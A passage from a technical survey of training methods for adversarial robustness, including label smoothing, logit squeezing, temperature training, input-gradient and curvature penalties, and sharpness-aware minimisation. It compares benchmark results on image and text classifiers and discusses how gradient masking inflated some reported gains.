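Adversarial training shrinks both parts of the fraction, but it shrinks the denominator much more. Shafahi and colleagues therefore asked whether shrinking the logits directly would also bring the gradients down. Besides label smoothing, they tested logit squeezing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had introduced. It adds a penalty on the overall size of a batch's logits Z:

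min over θ of Σ L(θ, x, y) + β · ‖Z‖

On MNIST, label smoothing alone gave 0% accuracy under PGD. It reduced the gradients, but it also reduced the correct class's lead over the others enough to cancel the benefit. Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images gave about 11% accuracy without smoothing and 76.8% with it. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the noise extends the small gradients from the training images to the altered images around them.

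### Image results that stronger attacks overturned

On CIFAR-10, combining logit squeezing with noise appeared to beat adversarial training. The resulting network had 92.7% clean accuracy and 52.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which took about four times as much computation to train. But the accuracy of a similar squeezed network fell from 52.3% under 20 steps to 40.9% under 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues accepted that this network was less robust than the adversarially trained one under such long attacks, but still recommended the method for its speed and clean accuracy.

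Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already found a much larger drop on MNIST. They trained a network with logit squeezing and noise, at the same nominal strengths as a network that Shafahi and colleagues later reported as 72.4% robust. Its accuracy was 70.6% under PGD with the usual settings, 39.0% with more and larger steps, and 5.0% when the attack was restarted from 10,000 random points. An adversarially trained network fell only from 95.2% to 88.0% under the same attacks.

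The stronger attack also reversed the ranking on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, twice the usual budget, logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy under ordinary PGD, compared with 16.0% for adversarial training. With 400 steps and 100 restarts, accuracy fell to 1.7% for logit squeezing and 6.7% for adversarial training. Plots of the loss around MNIST images showed many separate peaks, and PGD tends to stop at the nearest one. The CIFAR-10 tests used much weaker squeezing than Shafahi and colleagues did, so they do not show how far accuracy would fall for the most heavily squeezed networks.

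Fu and colleagues ran a similar series of attacks on label smoothing without noise. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.9, which sets the target for the correct class to only 19%. The table compares its percentage accuracy at 8/255 with that of an adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01 | 52.32 |
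| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| PGD with an adaptive step size | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| PGD from varied starting points | 0.15 | 49.13 |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

Two results point to masking. Accuracy rose when PGD took more, smaller steps, although a longer search should find at least as many adversarial examples. Adversarial examples made on another network also lowered accuracy far more than running PGD on the smoothed network. Label smoothing had made adversarial examples hard to find from the original image. Replacing the usual loss with one based on the lead barely helped the attack (74.1%), so the problem lay in where the search started and how far it moved.

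Goibert had reported gains on three image datasets under FGSM, an iterated version of it, and two attacks that look for the smallest successful change. Such gains are weak evidence of robustness, because the result can depend on where the attack starts. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the smoothed network kept 37.8% accuracy even under Carlini and Wagner's attack when the attack started from the original image, but only 8.5% when it started from a black one.

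*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that training image networks at a high temperature gives "enormous robustness" to gradient-based attacks. High-temperature training also made defensive distillation look more robust than it was, so resistance to gradient-based attacks is weak evidence of robustness here.

### Label smoothing on text

*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned BERT with label smoothing at α = 0.45, which sets the correct class's target probability to 77.5% on two-class tasks. It measured attack success on 1,000 test texts per dataset. Smoothing barely changed clean accuracy, and larger values of α brought no further benefit.

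On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate fell from 96.4% to 88.9%, raising accuracy under attack from 3.3% to 10.2%. On AG News, the success rate fell from 88.3% to 77.5%. On SNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it barely changed, from 96.5% to 96.2%. Adversarial label smoothing gave similar results. When Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, the gains under TextFooler were at most about two points.

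Smoothing appeared to help much more against SemAttack, which uses the model's gradients, than against TextFooler, which does not. On Yelp restaurant reviews, SemAttack's success rate fell from 93.6% to 36.2% with smoothing, while TextFooler still succeeded on 92.9% of texts. The attacks follow different rules for changing words, so their rates are not strictly comparable. But a defence that works mainly against the attack with more information is probably hiding gradients, as label smoothing does on images.

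The smaller gains under TextFooler are harder to dismiss, because a classifier with 77.5% confidence is far from the extremes at which rounding hides the effect of deleting a word. However, smoothing trains the classifier to give every text roughly the same score, which could leave TextFooler with smaller score differences to guide its search. Testing with an attack that uses only the predicted label would help show how much of the gain is real.

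### The Wang and Lin benchmark

In January 2025, Wang and Lin compared seven existing defences and one of their own on six datasets. Three of the existing defences, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, perturb embeddings. The other four were Flooding-X, both kinds of label smoothing, and training at T = 10. They attacked the full test sets with TextFooler and TextBugger, except on two commonsense question-answering tasks, where they used only TextFooler.

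Their own method, TTSO++, adjusts the training temperature for each text according to the entropy H of the predicted probabilities p:

T = 10 + 0.5 · H(p)

Entropy is zero when a prediction is completely certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, its maximum is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so T ranges only from 10 to 10.35. This is a very small change to the fixed-temperature method, which Wang and Lin call TTSO.

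The table gives DeBERTa's results in per cent. Each pair shows accuracy under TextFooler, then under TextBugger. MR is the Rotten Tomatoes set of film reviews. In MRPC, the classifier judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in SciTail, whether a scientific statement follows from a given sentence. Clean accuracy is the average over the four datasets.

| Training | Clean | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
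|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.35 | 8.57 / 39.65 | 9.94 / 34.24 | 2.96 / 9.86 | 47.04 / 33.82 |
| PGD | 91.52 | 8.73 / 38.88 | 5.35 / 30.11 | 3.71 / 10.55 | 43.32 / 30.39 |
| FreeLB | 92.13 | 10.32 / 44.10 | 8.63 / 34.80 | 8.58 / 15.07 | 47.04 / 33.68 |
| TAVAT | 92.83 | 11.04 / 47.01 | 10.60 / 38.37 | 6.61 / 16.23 | 50.19 / 39.98 |
| Flooding-X | 92.42 | 7.36 / 31.74 | 6.66 / 35.46 | 3.30 / 10.20 | 46.28 / 32.22 |
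| Label smoothing | 92.49 | 22.24 / 54.48 | 17.45 / 45.31 | 8.58 / 12.87 | 48.64 / 35.04 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 92.28 | 15.76 / 52.22 | 17.92 / 46.53 | 6.14 / 17.45 | 50.85 / 43.09 |
| TTSO | 92.29 | 55.02 / 65.84 | 47.84 / 56.75 | 50.78 / 54.38 | 55.13 / 50.05 |
| TTSO++ | 92.16 | 56.07 / 66.23 | 49.44 / 57.22 | 50.99 / 55.12 | 56.02 / 51.32 |

TTSO++ came first in every comparison on these four datasets, including those with BERT, RoBERTa and BGE-M3. On SST-2 with BGE-M3, adversarial training had almost no effect, but TTSO raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 46.0%. TTSO++ had a much smaller lead over the embedding methods on the commonsense tasks. On SIQA, one of these tasks, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 58.0% with no defence, 59.2% with TTSO, 62.3% with TAVAT and 63.0% with TTSO++.

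Flooding-X often did worse than no defence. On SST-2, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 11.6% but lowered RoBERTa's from 7.8% to 5.4%. Wang and Lin argue that keeping the loss above a floor stops the classifier from learning fine distinctions between classes, and that the method treats easy and hard texts alike.

### Temperature training under a calibrated attack

Wang and Lin attribute the success of temperature training to softer, better-calibrated predictions, but the predictions are softer only while the logits are divided by T. Removing the division after training at T = 10 makes the gaps between logits ten times larger. With two classes, the rounding that misleads TextFooler then affects every text for which the classifier's top probability at that temperature was above about 85%.

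For this reason, Raina and colleagues calibrated the temperature before attacking their own high-temperature classifiers. They trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes at T = 200. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.6% without calibration and 26.8% with it, compared with 18.8% for a classifier trained at T = 1. The real gain was therefore 8 points, about a fifth of the apparent gain, and the standard deviation of accuracy across training runs was 4.6 points. Clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%.

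Wang and Lin describe attacking with the default settings of TextAttack, a standard software library, and mention no calibration step. Their results also look uncalibrated. The two papers share a dataset, an attack and a training temperature of 10, so their gains are directly comparable. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the film reviews under TextFooler, for Wang and Lin's default attack and Raina and colleagues' calibrated one.

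| Model | Default, ordinary training | Default, T = 10 | Calibrated, ordinary training | Calibrated, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.94 | 35.27 | 21.01 | 25.88 |
| RoBERTa | 6.75 | 42.40 | 17.01 | 21.96 |
| DeBERTa | 9.94 | 47.84 | 18.79 | 23.23 |

The gain is 31 to 38 points under the default attack and 4 to 5 points under the calibrated one. The undefended classifiers also differ between the papers, so other details of training or attack must have varied, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

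Temperature training's large lead in the benchmark is therefore probably due mostly to masking. If its real gain on the film reviews is about 5 points, it would fall behind PGD on BERT, where PGD gained 9. It would probably stay ahead on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, where PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT gained less than a point or lost accuracy. The ranking of TTSO++ over TTSO is also doubtful, because they mostly differ by one to three points, less than the variation between runs that Raina and colleagues observed at high temperatures.

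In Raina and colleagues' own comparison, a high temperature still protected DeBERTa better than perturbing embeddings did. Under calibrated TextFooler, temperature alone (T = 200) gave 26.8% accuracy. Adding it to embedding perturbation raised accuracy from 17.7% to 24.6% with PGD, from 19.5% to 25.2% with FreeLB and from 15.1% to 27.4% with ASCC, so most of the protection in these combinations seems to come from the temperature.

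The benefit depends on the dataset. On AG News, training at T = 20 lowered accuracy under calibrated TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With about a tenth of the training articles, the same temperature raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%, so the method may help mainly when labelled text is scarce. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, T = 20 had no effect, and T = 200 raised accuracy from 6.5% to 11.8% but lowered clean accuracy by seven points.

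Developers therefore have to choose the temperature for each dataset. Robustness peaked at similar temperatures for all four attacks that Raina and colleagues tried, so tuning against one attack may be enough, provided the developer calibrates the classifier before each attack.

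## Penalising the loss gradient at the input

During training, a gradient penalty measures and reduces how strongly the loss depends on each pixel value, whereas label smoothing and high training temperatures change a classifier's sensitivity only indirectly. The penalty requires no adversarial examples, and the deployed network performs the same operations as one trained without it.

### The first-order estimate

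Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A small change δ raises the loss by about δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + …, with one term per pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ separately between −ε and ε. The best choice is ε with the same sign as gᵢ, which is the FGSM step, and every term then contributes ε|gᵢ|:

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

If the mean absolute gradient over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values is 0.01, the sum ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is 30.72. Shifting every pixel value by 8/255 in the direction that increases the loss then raises the loss by about 0.96, which would lower the probability of the correct class from 95% to about 36%. If the signs of the shifts were random, most of the terms would cancel and the loss would typically change by only about 0.02.

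Training can minimise this estimate directly:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁ ]

With λ = ε, this penalty approximates adversarial training without searching for the worst image. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images is, to first order, equivalent to using the same penalty with λ = ε/2. Against an ℓ2 attacker, who moves along the gradient itself, the penalty becomes the gradient's Euclidean length.

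In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, small networks trained with gradient penalties or on adversarial examples from FGSM or PGD all reached about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, and a linear estimate of the loss is most accurate for such small changes.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that, in common networks before training, the sum of absolute gradients grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. An image eight times as wide and tall has 64 times as many values, so the sum is eight times as large. Networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images showed the same growth, but strong adversarial training reduced it.

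### Double backpropagation

To lower the penalty, training has to know how the pixel gradient depends on the weights. Double backpropagation finds this out in three steps:

1. Run a forward pass to get the loss.
2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient for every pixel value, and add up the absolute values.
3. Run another backward pass through both earlier steps, to get the gradient of the loss plus the penalty for every weight.

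Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count five passes through the network for a training update with an input-gradient penalty, compared with two for an ordinary update and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replaced the second differentiation with a small test step. They find the direction d in which the loss rises fastest, treat it as fixed, and estimate the gradient's length from two values of the loss:

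‖∇ₓL‖₂ ≈ ( L(x + h·d) − L(x) ) / h

This was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks and 10% faster on the smaller networks used for MNIST.

### Early results

Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation, which penalises the loss gradient at the input, in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez tested it as a defence on small networks that recognise digits and letters. The penalised networks resisted FGSM examples made for other networks, and usually did better than adversarially trained ones when the perturbations were large. But Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that the networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, and they had chosen the penalty's strength using black-box examples.

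Finlay and Oberman used stronger tests. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other methods, and recorded the smallest change that succeeded on each image. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 5.22 |
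| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.15 |
| PGD training at 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.82 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.10 |

Finlay and Oberman say adversarial training is about five points more robust than their best models, but the gap at 8/255 is 12.7 points. The network trained with PGD at 2/255 also beat the one trained with the stronger penalty on all three accuracy measures, so the penalty's only advantage was that it halved the training time.

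Training with the stronger penalty on ImageNet took 34 hours, compared with 20 for ordinary training. Against perturbations of size 2/255, the penalty raised top-five accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2%. At 8/255, top-five accuracy with the penalty was only 4.1%.

### Where the linear estimate fails

A small gradient is not enough to make a network robust. Finlay and Oberman prove that no change of size ε or less can flip a prediction if

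( ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε

Here ℓ(x) is the loss on the clean image, ℓ₀ is the level below which the prediction is always correct, and ω(ε) is the largest error of the linear estimate within the budget ε. Suppose the loss can rise by 1 before the label flips and the gradient norm is 20. At ε = 8/255 the estimated rise is 0.63, so the prediction is safe if ω(ε) is below 0.37. In practice, ω(ε) can only be estimated for a deep network, so the bound does not certify real classifiers.

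On a smooth loss, the error in the first-order estimate is roughly proportional to ε², so doubling the budget ε doubles the estimated rise in loss but roughly quadruples the error.

Many networks are also not smooth. Their units use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. This makes the logits exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space, but their gradients change abruptly at the borders, so a gradient measured at one image describes only the region that contains it. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which penalises changes in the prediction using a local linear description of the network. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass per update, but its description covers a single region, whereas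 PGD can cross into others.

A confident network can also have a small loss gradient without being robust. With two classes, the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = −(1 − p) · ∇ₓ(z_y − z_j)

where p is the probability of the correct class and z_y − z_j is its lead. At p = 99.99%, the loss gradient is 10,000 times smaller than the gradient of the lead. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by making the network more confident, which is also how defensive distillation masked its gradients.

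Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that ten steps of PGD against an undefended ResNet-50 failed on 0.25% of ImageNet images. The gradient norm averaged 0.03 on those images and about 3,000 on the images where PGD succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, so the tiny gradients had probably only hidden the adversarial examples from PGD.

### Penalties on the logits and on curvature

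High confidence can make the loss gradient small even when the logits are sensitive to the input. One way to avoid this problem is to penalise the logits' gradients, which do not pass through the softmax. The Jacobian J contains the derivative of each class's logit with respect to each pixel value, giving 10 × 3,072 entries on CIFAR-10. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) adds the square root of the sum of its squared entries to the loss, in a short phase after ordinary training.

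Computing every row of the Jacobian takes one gradient per class, which would be slow with ImageNet's thousand classes. A faster method is to pick a random direction v and compute the gradient of the weighted sum v·z of the logits. Averaged over many directions, the squared length of this gradient is proportional to the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that one direction per update is enough in practice. In *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (2023), choosing informative directions instead of random ones improved accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 2.5%.

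Training can also lower a Jacobian penalty by shrinking all the logits, which removes no adversarial examples. The ordinary loss limits this shrinking because it rises when the correct class's lead over the others gets smaller.

Curvature penalties address the error of the linear estimate. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, noticed that adversarial training makes the loss much flatter around each image, and tried to produce this effect directly. If the loss can rise by c before the label flips, and the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature ν, the smallest successful change has length

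r = (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

With c = 0.5 and ‖g‖ = 1, an attacker must change the image by 0.5 if the loss is nearly linear, by 0.31 if its curvature ν is 4, and by only 0.09 if ν is 100. The gradient at the image is the same in all three cases.

Their method, CURE, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away:

‖∇L(x + h·z) − ∇L(x)‖²

CURE takes a step along the direction z, which is the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. The step has to be finite because the exact second derivative of a ReLU network's logits is zero inside each linear region. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE on CIFAR-10, a wide network had 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. When Croce and Hein retested both networks with AutoAttack, they measured 38.5% for CURE and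 44.0% for adversarial training. The two networks lost about the same amount of accuracy under the new attack, so most of CURE's robustness was real.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search for the point within the budget where the linear estimate of the loss is least accurate, then penalise both the error at that point and the estimated rise in loss. The search resembles PGD but needs fewer steps. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with two steps of this search had 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, while one trained with two-step adversarial training had 0%.

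On ImageNet at 4/255, their method reached 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 PGD steps, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. The accuracy figures come from 1,000 images and an attack weaker than the strongest one they used on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein re-evaluated their best CIFAR-10 model, they measured 52.84%, almost the same as the 52.81% the paper had reported. At 16/255 on ImageNet the method failed, with 6.1% robust and 51.2% clean accuracy, but adversarial training was no better under attack.

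### The natural-input-gradients study

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues went back to the plain ℓ1 penalty, computed only on natural, meaning unaltered, images. Their main network was a Swin Transformer, an image model with smooth activation functions. They started from pretrained weights and trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet, minimising

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 adjusts the budget to the network's rescaled pixel values. The comparison network started from the same weights and trained on examples from three PGD steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack.

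| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long per batch. The gap in robust accuracy grew with the perturbation budget, from 0.4 to 4.5 points, as expected from a linear estimate. The gap may be underestimated at the lower budgets, because the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, and reducing the loss's weight to match, raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

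Smooth activation functions were essential. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no sharp corner. They trained each version for 50 epochs and again tested with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
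| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. Much of the difference comes from double backpropagation, which differentiates the slope of each activation function. A ReLU's slope is always 0 or 1, so the derivative of that slope is zero almost everywhere, and the update does not account for how switching a unit on or off would change the penalty. GELU's slope varies smoothly, so the update can account for how changes in slope affect the penalty.

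Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results show that ReLU networks can still gain something from a gradient penalty. This may be partly because their finite-difference step can cross nearby borders between the network's linear regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training collapsed even on smooth networks unless they used an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate. Unsuitable training settings may therefore be another reason for earlier failures.

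The evidence against gradient masking is good. AutoAttack includes a black-box attack, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks increased the success rate by only 0.02 points. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Examples transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective than direct PGD, leaving 63.6% accuracy instead of 54%.

The CIFAR-10 results are less impressive. With the penalty, a small PreActResNet-18 reached 77.7% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for adversarial training. That baseline is weak. Teymourian and colleagues trained the same architecture with only two PGD steps and measured 83.8% and 42.3%, both better than with the penalty. A two-step update takes six passes by the same count, one more than the penalty. The two projects used different training settings, but the comparison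 suggests that the penalty's advantage may not extend to small networks.

The remaining gap on ImageNet seems to come from how the networks behave away from the training images. On clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had almost the same gradient length and curvature, but along the path of an attack, curvature rose much faster in the penalised network and its loss ended higher. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) had already repeated an older criticism that such penalties constrain the network only very near the training examples. Applying the penalty to adversarial images instead of clean ones raised robust accuracy to 56.5%, slightly above adversarial training, but this requires the search for adversarial images that the penalty was meant to avoid.

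The study also tested whether the direction of the gradient matters. In robust networks, the gradient is largest along the edges of objects, while in ordinary networks it is larger in flat areas. A network trained so that its class gradients followed the image's edges, with no penalty on gradient size, reached 35.0% robust accuracy and 76.8% clean accuracy.

*DeepDefense* (2025) also constrains the gradient's direction. It trains the gradient to be parallel to the input, so that changes at right angles to the input have no first-order effect on the loss. But an ℓ∞ attacker can also change the input in other directions, and the largest first-order increase in the loss is still ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. Alignment does not reduce this increase unless the gradient's ℓ₁ norm also shrinks.

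Smooth activations may provide some of the benefit without a penalty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) recommends them as a way to lower curvature that takes less computation than penalising the Jacobian. Its goal is to stabilise explanations of which pixels influenced a prediction, so it is only indirect evidence about accuracy under attack.

### Gradient penalties on text

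For text, the penalty applies to the gradient with respect to the embeddings. Replacing a word's embedding e with another word's embedding e′ changes the loss by about

(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL, which is at most ‖e′ − e‖ · ‖∇ₑL‖

A penalty can reduce the length of the gradient, but the attacker's choice of word determines how far the input moves in embedding space. Suppose the gradient has length 0.5 and the curvature is 1. For a move of 0.1, the linear term raises the loss by at most 0.05, and the curvature term adds 0.005. For a synonym at distance 4, the linear term could raise the loss by 2, but the curvature term grows to 8, so the linear estimate is no longer useful.

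Synonyms can be far apart in the classifier's embedding space because attackers usually choose them using different vectors. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), for instance, takes up to eight neighbours of each word from a space built to keep opposites apart, while the classifier uses another set of embeddings. Even so, some words can be replaced safely. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) calculates how far an embedding can move without changing the prediction, and proves for certain texts that no single-word replacement, whether or not it is a synonym, can change the label.

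Ren and colleagues' attack on IMDB reviews reduced accuracy far more when it tried each synonym on the classifier than when it chose synonyms by gradient. A defence that controlled only the first-order effect of a substitution would not address that difference.

Researchers have applied such penalties to language models mainly for purposes other than defending against adversarial examples. JacHess, from *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), penalises the Jacobian and the second derivatives of a model's hidden layers with respect to its inputs. It samples a few dimensions at a time to limit computation. A version in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) alternates between ordinary training and applying the penalty to unlabelled text.

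Adversarial training with very small embedding changes is nearly equivalent to a gradient penalty, and it provides the closest evidence of how well the penalty would defend against word substitution. In the TextDefender benchmark, PGD training with a budget of 0.01 raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks on AG News by less than three percentage points, so a plain gradient penalty would probably add little too.

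Controlling curvature as well as the gradient might help more than controlling the gradient alone. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) bound the effect of a word substitution by the sum of a linear term and a quadratic term, and train the model to keep both small. They argue that defences based only on the gradient fail when the gradient changes sharply between a word and its substitute.

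## Training for flat minima

Training for flat minima makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the network's weights, whereas gradient and curvature penalties make it less sensitive to changes in the input. Researchers developed the approach to improve accuracy on new data, and some later found that it also makes classifiers somewhat harder to attack, even though it doesn't use adversarial examples in training.

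### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if it rises quickly. Suppose two minima have the same loss, but moving the weights a distance d adds 50d² to the loss at one and 0.5d² at the other. Moving them by 0.1 then adds 0.5 at the sharp minimum and 0.005 at the flat one.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, lowers the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights w:

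min over w of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v)

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, with the change applied to the weights instead of the image. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest: v = ρ · g / ‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + v.
4. Go back to w and apply the second gradient there: w ← w − τ · ∇L(w + v), where τ is the learning rate.

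An update takes two forward and two backward passes, about twice the computation of an ordinary update. The weight change is small. If ρ = 0.4 were spread evenly over the 11 million weights of a PreActResNet-18, each weight would move by about 0.0001.

On CIFAR-100, SAM cut a wide network's error on ordinary test images from 18.8% to 16.5%, even though Foret and colleagues let the network without SAM train for up to twice as many epochs.

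### From weight changes to input changes

Consider one linear layer, which turns an input x into Wx. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, while changing the weights by V adds Vx. These are equal if

V = W δ xᵀ / ‖x‖²

because xᵀx is ‖x‖². The layer's output therefore changes in the same way whether an attacker alters the input by δ or somebody alters the weights by V. The length of V is at most ‖W‖ · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. For an image of length 25, a change of length 0.125 and ‖W‖ = 2, it is at most 0.01.

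Although that is far below ρ = 0.4, SAM may not give the almost complete protection this suggests, because V is tailored to one image and SAM computes a single weight change for the whole batch. A change that ruins the prediction for one image may barely affect the average loss. Convolutional layers also use the same weights at every position in the image, so the required V may not be available.

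Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, prove a related inequality for a network's output f and its first layer W₁:

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖

If small changes to the first layer's weights hardly affect the output, small changes to the image hardly affect it either. Training for a flat minimum therefore indirectly penalises large input gradients. In experiments on two image datasets, networks with smaller weight gradients also had smaller input gradients. But flatness bounds input gradients only at and near the training images, and gradient penalties have the same weakness.

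Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, argue that SAM makes networks rely more on robust features. They prove this for a linear classifier on artificial data like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one robust feature that is right with probability p and n weak features equal to η · y plus noise. Their measure R is the weight on the robust feature divided by the total weight on the weak ones:

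- Ordinary training gives R = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη).
- Adversarial training with a budget ε below η gives R = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2n(η − ε)).
- SAM gives a larger R than ordinary training, by a factor of about 1 + 2ε²/3 if the weight change ε is small.

With η = 0.03, an adversarial budget of 0.015 doubles R, while a SAM weight change of 0.4 raises it by 11%.

Even 11% seems too high. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, gives a proof that changes only the robust feature's weight. The proof also omits a division by 2n in an exponent. Restoring it gives a factor of 1 + ε²/(3n), so SAM still shifts weight towards the robust feature, but with 10,000 weak features the increase is only about 0.0005%.

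Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not carry over directly to networks with several layers, though they believe the insight does. The case for SAM as a defence therefore depends on experiments.

### Results on images

Zhang and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks and attacked them with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 (about 0.125), a quarter of the usual 0.5. SGD and Adam are ordinary training algorithms. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

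| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9 | 13.9 | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 43.6 | 77.7 | 19.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | – | – | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 52.4 |

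The table omits ρ = 0.3 because the paper gives two different robust accuracies for it on CIFAR-10, 47.8% and 57.8%.

SAM improved clean and robust accuracy on both datasets. The paper introduces the result with a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, which compares SAM with Adam. Switching from Adam to SGD accounts for 8 of the 22 points.

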